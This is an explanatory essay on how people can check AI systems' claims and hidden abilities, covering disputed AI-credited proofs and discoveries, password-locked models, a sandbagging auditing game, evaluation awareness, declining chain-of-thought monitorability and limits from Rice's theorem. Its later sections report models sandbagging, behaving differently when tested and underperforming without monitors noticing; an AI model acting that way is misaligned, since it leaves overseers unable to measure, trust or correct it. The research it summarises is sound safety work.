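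Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI published its new mathematics and computer science results immediately but left the release of the physics material to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. AGMAI, an unpaid group of nine mathematicians that advises AI companies, called for the physics material's immediate release but could not require it. At a Royal Society meeting in London three days after the announcement, mathematicians complained that secrecy made needless errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress, according to Hindustan Times.

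The committee spent much of its time checking whether OpenAI had proved what it had announced. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the members were still withholding the written proof and did not claim to understand it fully. On 25 November they released everything else they had, marking each item as unassessed.

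Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim had been "a bit too weak". It didn't establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work.

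Douglas and his colleagues see this as a reason to hold results briefly so that experts can publish an assessment with them. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had already told the public that the proof existed. If the company had waited until the check was over to announce it, nobody would have had to decide whether to believe a claim they couldn't examine. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the secrecy left misleading claims unchallenged for a month.

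Woit's main objection concerns what "existence" means. One way to prove that something exists is to build a series of approximations and show that some of them must get closer and closer to a limit. For example, infinitely many points inside a box must cluster somewhere, but knowing this doesn't show where. The official description of the prize problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes this kind of proof unless it also establishes properties of the limit. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is the kind the description excludes. Jaffe sits on the committee that accepted the proof, and Witten called it a "very important milestone". The proof could be a milestone without meeting the prize's terms. Mathematicians can now study the code to find out which properties it establishes.

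OpenAI also claimed to have rigorously constructed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the theory that describes the known particles. Woit says the material has nothing to do with the Standard Model because it leaves out the Higgs field, an essential part of that theory. A proof assistant can't settle this dispute, because the question is whether the company's description fits the mathematics.

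Even a correct proof doesn't show how much a system could do on other problems. OpenAI's model built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished the job by the 1990s. He guessed that a proof of the mass gap was still far off because there is no comparable work to build on. On his account, the proof is good evidence that the model can complete a very long and difficult programme that someone else began, but weaker evidence that it could have invented the programme.

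### What had the model already been told?

The same question came up in a biology dispute over a discovery that people can partly check. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked 950 AI agents to search DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of the enzymes. The arrangement is similar to CRISPR, a bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes.

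Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the system for four years and had identified its main parts more than a year earlier. The team hadn't published this, but its members had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), the company said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

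If Mestre is right that he found the same system, the system is more likely to be real. But the discovery is then weaker evidence of what Claude can do, because a model that had learned of his findings would probably have reported them too. Other biologists can look for the DNA pattern themselves, and laboratories can test what the system does, which is still unknown, but neither check would show whether Claude worked it out on its own.

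To check the claim, outsiders would need information that only Anthropic has. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's unpublished findings and examine the agents' records. The company said its scientists gave only high-level direction, but it didn't publish the exact prompts, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the wording had helped. A better test would repeat the search on newly collected DNA that nobody had analysed. A biologist could also hide an invented pattern in artificial sequences and see whether the agents found it, though a planted pattern might be easier to spot than a natural one.

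### When the only test is to act

Some claims are even harder to test, such as a superintelligence's claim that its plan to change the climate or release a new organism is safe. Success at a goal is poor evidence of safety. Someone who bets on Deep Blue can be confident that it will win without knowing which pieces it will sacrifice. That doesn't matter in chess, but a real plan might sacrifice things that people care about. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* warns that people could expect a superintelligence to achieve its goals and still be unable to foresee harmful side effects.

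Simple, closed settings are exceptions. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the best reply to every move can't lose, even to a superintelligence. If a plan had only a few possible actions and outcomes, people could check them all before starting. A plan that affects an ecosystem or an economy has too many to check, and some would involve causes nobody has thought of.

A record of safe plans is limited evidence that a system won't cause a rare disaster. If one in 100 of its plans led to disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disaster in 300 plans. To rule out a risk of one in a million with 95% confidence, people would need about three million safe plans. The earlier plans would also have to resemble the new one, and a system might behave differently when the stakes were higher.

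People can reduce the risk by starting with small trials and reversible steps, but some dangers appear only at full scale or when people add something new to the process. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the new fuel would add very little. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Although the designers understood the bomb far better than the people it harmed, they discovered their mistake through the test itself.

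Waiting for proof that a plan is safe can also cause irreversible harm. If a superintelligence proposed a way to stop a pandemic, each month of trials might reveal a dangerous side effect, but people would die of the disease in the meantime.

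## What can behaviour reveal about abilities that a system does not show?

Testers can confirm a claimed ability when a system succeeds at a task that requires it. People also need to know what a system could do but hasn't done, such as whether it could break into a power station's computers. If it breaks into a realistic copy of those computers without help, it has the ability, but if it fails, the tester learns only that it didn't break in on that occasion, with those instructions.

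*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get the model to do the task well. A prompt that tells the model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't, because it supplies the ability. To show that a model lacks an ability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all.

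### What a hundred failures show

Suppose a system makes 100 independent attempts at a task and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A limit of 3% may not be low enough, because someone who wants to misuse the system can try many times. A system that succeeds on average once in every 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all 100 of the tester's attempts, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in an attacker's 1,000. The attacker can ignore the failures if success is easy to recognise, as it is with a break-in.

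The limit also applies only to the prompts and tools the tester used, and only if the system was trying to succeed. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 90% chance that the system lacks the ability and a 10% chance that it is hiding it. The system would fail all 100 trials in either case, so the chances remain 90% and 10% after the test, and more failures of the same kind wouldn't change them.

### Why an ability can stay hidden

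Sometimes a system doesn't show an ability because testers haven't found the right way to ask. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a system's best performance, and small changes in how testers do this can make a large difference. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised a language model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. Anyone who had tested the same model without those words would have badly underestimated it.

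In other cases nobody has thought to test for the ability. Sixteenth-century commanders could have questioned a modern physicist for weeks about cannons and fortifications without learning that the physicist knew how to make a nuclear bomb. Testers can look for unexpected abilities by giving a system varied, open-ended work, but they will see only the abilities that the work happens to require.

A system may also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. An AI company could train a model to do badly on safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' high emissions from regulators. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it to, for example to avoid restrictions on its use.

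*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back on safety work, such as searching software for security flaws. Holding back on safety work can be harder to notice because there is often no answer key. If a system reports three flaws, a weaker overseer can check all three and still not know whether the system found a fourth.

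### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Researchers can't measure how well they detect hidden abilities unless they know which abilities are hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid some themselves, by training models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

Further training on a few good answers, known as fine-tuning, worked best. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often unlocked abilities in others, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords. One example is far too little to teach a model to program, so the training must mostly have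 brought out an ability already there.

Poor examples gave worse results. Locked models trained on examples from a weaker model learned to outperform that model but often remained well below their full ability. Rewarding correct answers without providing any examples also often worked, but only if the locked model already got some answers right. On hard mathematics problems, models locked to a very low level improved much less because they produced few correct answers to reward.

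These are serious limitations for testing a superintelligence. If it hid an ability that people lack, nobody could write the good examples. Testers could still reward success where they could recognise it, as with factoring a large number, but they would have nothing to reward if the system never succeeded.

### An auditing game

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people could find this out for themselves. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of the models sandbagged, doing worse than they could on at least one test unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three were harmless, but the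 red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to see whether this would mislead the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified only one of the five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. The team put the chance that each harmless model was sandbagging at over 90%. It also said it was confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was sandbagging on most of the tests.

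One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had for comparison. The red team had padded it with layers that did nothing. The blue team found the padded model suspicious partly because they expected a model of that apparent size to perform better. Anyone testing a superintelligence would have a similar problem, since they wouldn't know how well it should perform.

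Some prompts, including apparently irrelevant ones, improved the harmless models as much as the sandbagging models. The blue team had hoped that the right prompts would improve the sandbagging models much more.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. After training on a single answer, the model the team had wanted to deploy scored much higher on many tests, which revealed that it was sandbagging. But the team still classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. Later analysis showed that training on one example would have raised the other sandbagging model's score on a set of hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. The trigger raised it by only 13, so the gain from training would have exaggerated how much ability the model was hiding.

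Training can teach an ability as well as reveal one. In noughts and crosses, training on one example brought most of the models close to a perfect score, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves. A harmless model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training. A tester who trains a model first will get a better idea of what it can be made to do, but can't tell from the improvement alone whether it had been holding back.

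Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't reliably estimate error rates from one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice round. Their models may also have been easier to unlock than ones that underperform in pursuit of a goal. All the tests had clear right answers, and sandbagging could be harder to detect on open-ended work.

Researchers have also looked for sandbagging by adding random noise to the numbers that make up a model. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) explains that it can improve a sandbagging model's performance by disrupting the underperformance while leaving much of the ability intact. Testers need full access to the model to do this. When Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game, the results were ambiguous.

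*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for sandbagging that doesn't require knowing the model's true ability. The researchers ask a model data-analysis questions using two prompts. One contains only the task, and the other adds that a high score will lead to the removal of some of the model's abilities. If the model does much worse with the second prompt, it is probably holding back. Equal scores wouldn't rule out sandbagging, because the model might be holding back in both cases.

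### When a system recognises a test

Test results are a good guide to ordinary use only if a system behaves the same way in both. A system with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise when it is being tested, might not. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run.

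In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. It also reported an increase for Claude Opus 4.8, although Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that one set of automated tests showed the opposite and that Anthropic seems confident those tests were wrong. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

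A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily sandbagging, and might even try harder. Anthropic studied whether recognising tests affected Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing internal activity that the company associated with being tested. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in ordinary use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check in ordinary use.

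*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six models wrote with their internal activity. They built a probe of each model's activity from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt suggested that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an evaluator. They then used the probes to separate real conversations from test questions.

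At the best layer of each model, the probe rated a randomly chosen test question as more test-like than a randomly chosen conversation over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet an AI judge found no sign that the model had recognised a test in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The models were not much more likely to mention tests when the probe gave a stronger reading.

The probe may partly have responded to other differences, since people's chats rarely look like exam questions. But when the researchers strengthened the internal pattern the probe measured, several models mentioned tests more often. The pattern therefore seems to be related to recognising tests, though it poorly predicts whether a model will mention one.

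### Reading the reasoning and looking inside

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and people or other AI systems can monitor it. If a model works out the right answer in its chain of thought and then gives a wrong one, that is strong evidence of sandbagging. An innocent-looking chain of thought is much weaker evidence that the model was trying. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites an experiment in which, in 16–36% of cases, leading models underperformed and a monitor reading their reasoning did not notice.

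Chain-of-thought monitoring has become less informative for at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as describing a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

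These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to. OpenAI says the model is less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags without behaving better. OpenAI says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

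The written reasoning could reveal even less in future. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each piece of text, so the model can do more of its work without putting it into words. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until people could not follow any of a model's reasoning steps.

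Testers can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, the blue team used probes trained to distinguish honest from dishonest statements. The probes gave high readings for one of the sandbagging models across many tests, and the team learned more from these readings than from the model's answers. But harmless verbal habits also triggered the probes, and they didn't work on the other sandbagging model. The team had good reason not to rely on them, even though doing so would have improved its verdicts.

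*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes work differently from model to model and are poor at detecting kinds of deception they weren't trained on. To check a probe, testers need cases where they know a model is holding back. They can create such cases with password-locked models, but they might have none for a superintelligence. Even a perfect probe for deception would detect only that the system was hiding something, and testers would still have to find out what it could do.

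### Does mathematics rule out a reliable check?

No program can determine exactly what every other program can do by reading its code. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, explain the idea with an adversarial program. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever do some forbidden thing. Someone could then write a program that follows these steps:

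1. Run the checker on a copy of this program's own code.
2. If the checker answers "It never does the forbidden thing", do it.
3. If the checker answers "It does the forbidden thing", stop without doing it.

Either answer is wrong, so no checker can always answer correctly. The same reasoning applies to questions about abilities, such as whether a program would ever produce a working cyberattack.

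But the theorem doesn't rule out checking any particular program. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will never launch an attack. A checker can also be useful without covering every program, as long as it returns "unknown" when it can't reach an answer.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem and related results to argue that people can't verify in general that highly capable AI systems are safe. He accepts that a fixed system on a finite computer can be checked in principle by trying every possible input, but this could take impossibly long. At 8 bits per character, a 40-character prompt allows about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

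He also proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every self-modifying program whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He concludes that people can certify lasting safety only for systems that eventually stop changing what they do. This doesn't follow, because a property that no algorithm can decide for every program can still be proved for particular programs. Suppose the first version of a program prints 2, the second prints 4, and each later version prints a number two higher than the last. The program's output never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version prints an even number.

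Gumbau Mezquita also argues that every practical checker has blind spots, because it can observe a system on only finitely many inputs. This is true of a checker that only watches behaviour, which is why passing any number of tests can't prove that a system is safe. A checker that reads the code can sometimes do better. For example, if a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, a one-line proof shows that the result is even for every possible input, without testing any of them.

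He further claims that an adequate overseer of a general AI system would itself have to be a general AI system, and would raise the same problem of verification. But after Thomas Hales and his collaborators wrote out their proof of the Kepler conjecture in a form that software could check, small programs confirmed what twelve referees had been unable to certify. People could similarly require an AI system to prove that each new version of itself obeys a safety rule. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and notes that it would prevent the system from making safe changes whose proofs were too complex.

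He concedes that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever fail. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) draws the more careful conclusion that such results make a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use unlikely, but don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify.

Melo and colleagues take Rice's theorem as a reason to change how systems are built. Developers could start with parts that have proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties, instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. They could also filter the output. Suppose an image classifier is meant to report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. If the last step limits the number to that range, the reported confidence will stay within it whatever the rest of the system does. More generally, a "judge"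 program could check each output and replace any that it rejects with a safe default.

A filter like this could restrict what a system does even if nobody knew what it was capable of. But someone has to write a judge that recognises dangerous outputs. It is easy to write one that detects a number outside a range, but much harder to write one for computer code that might contain a new kind of attack. To recognise an attack that only a superintelligence could invent, the judge might need much of the superintelligence's knowledge.
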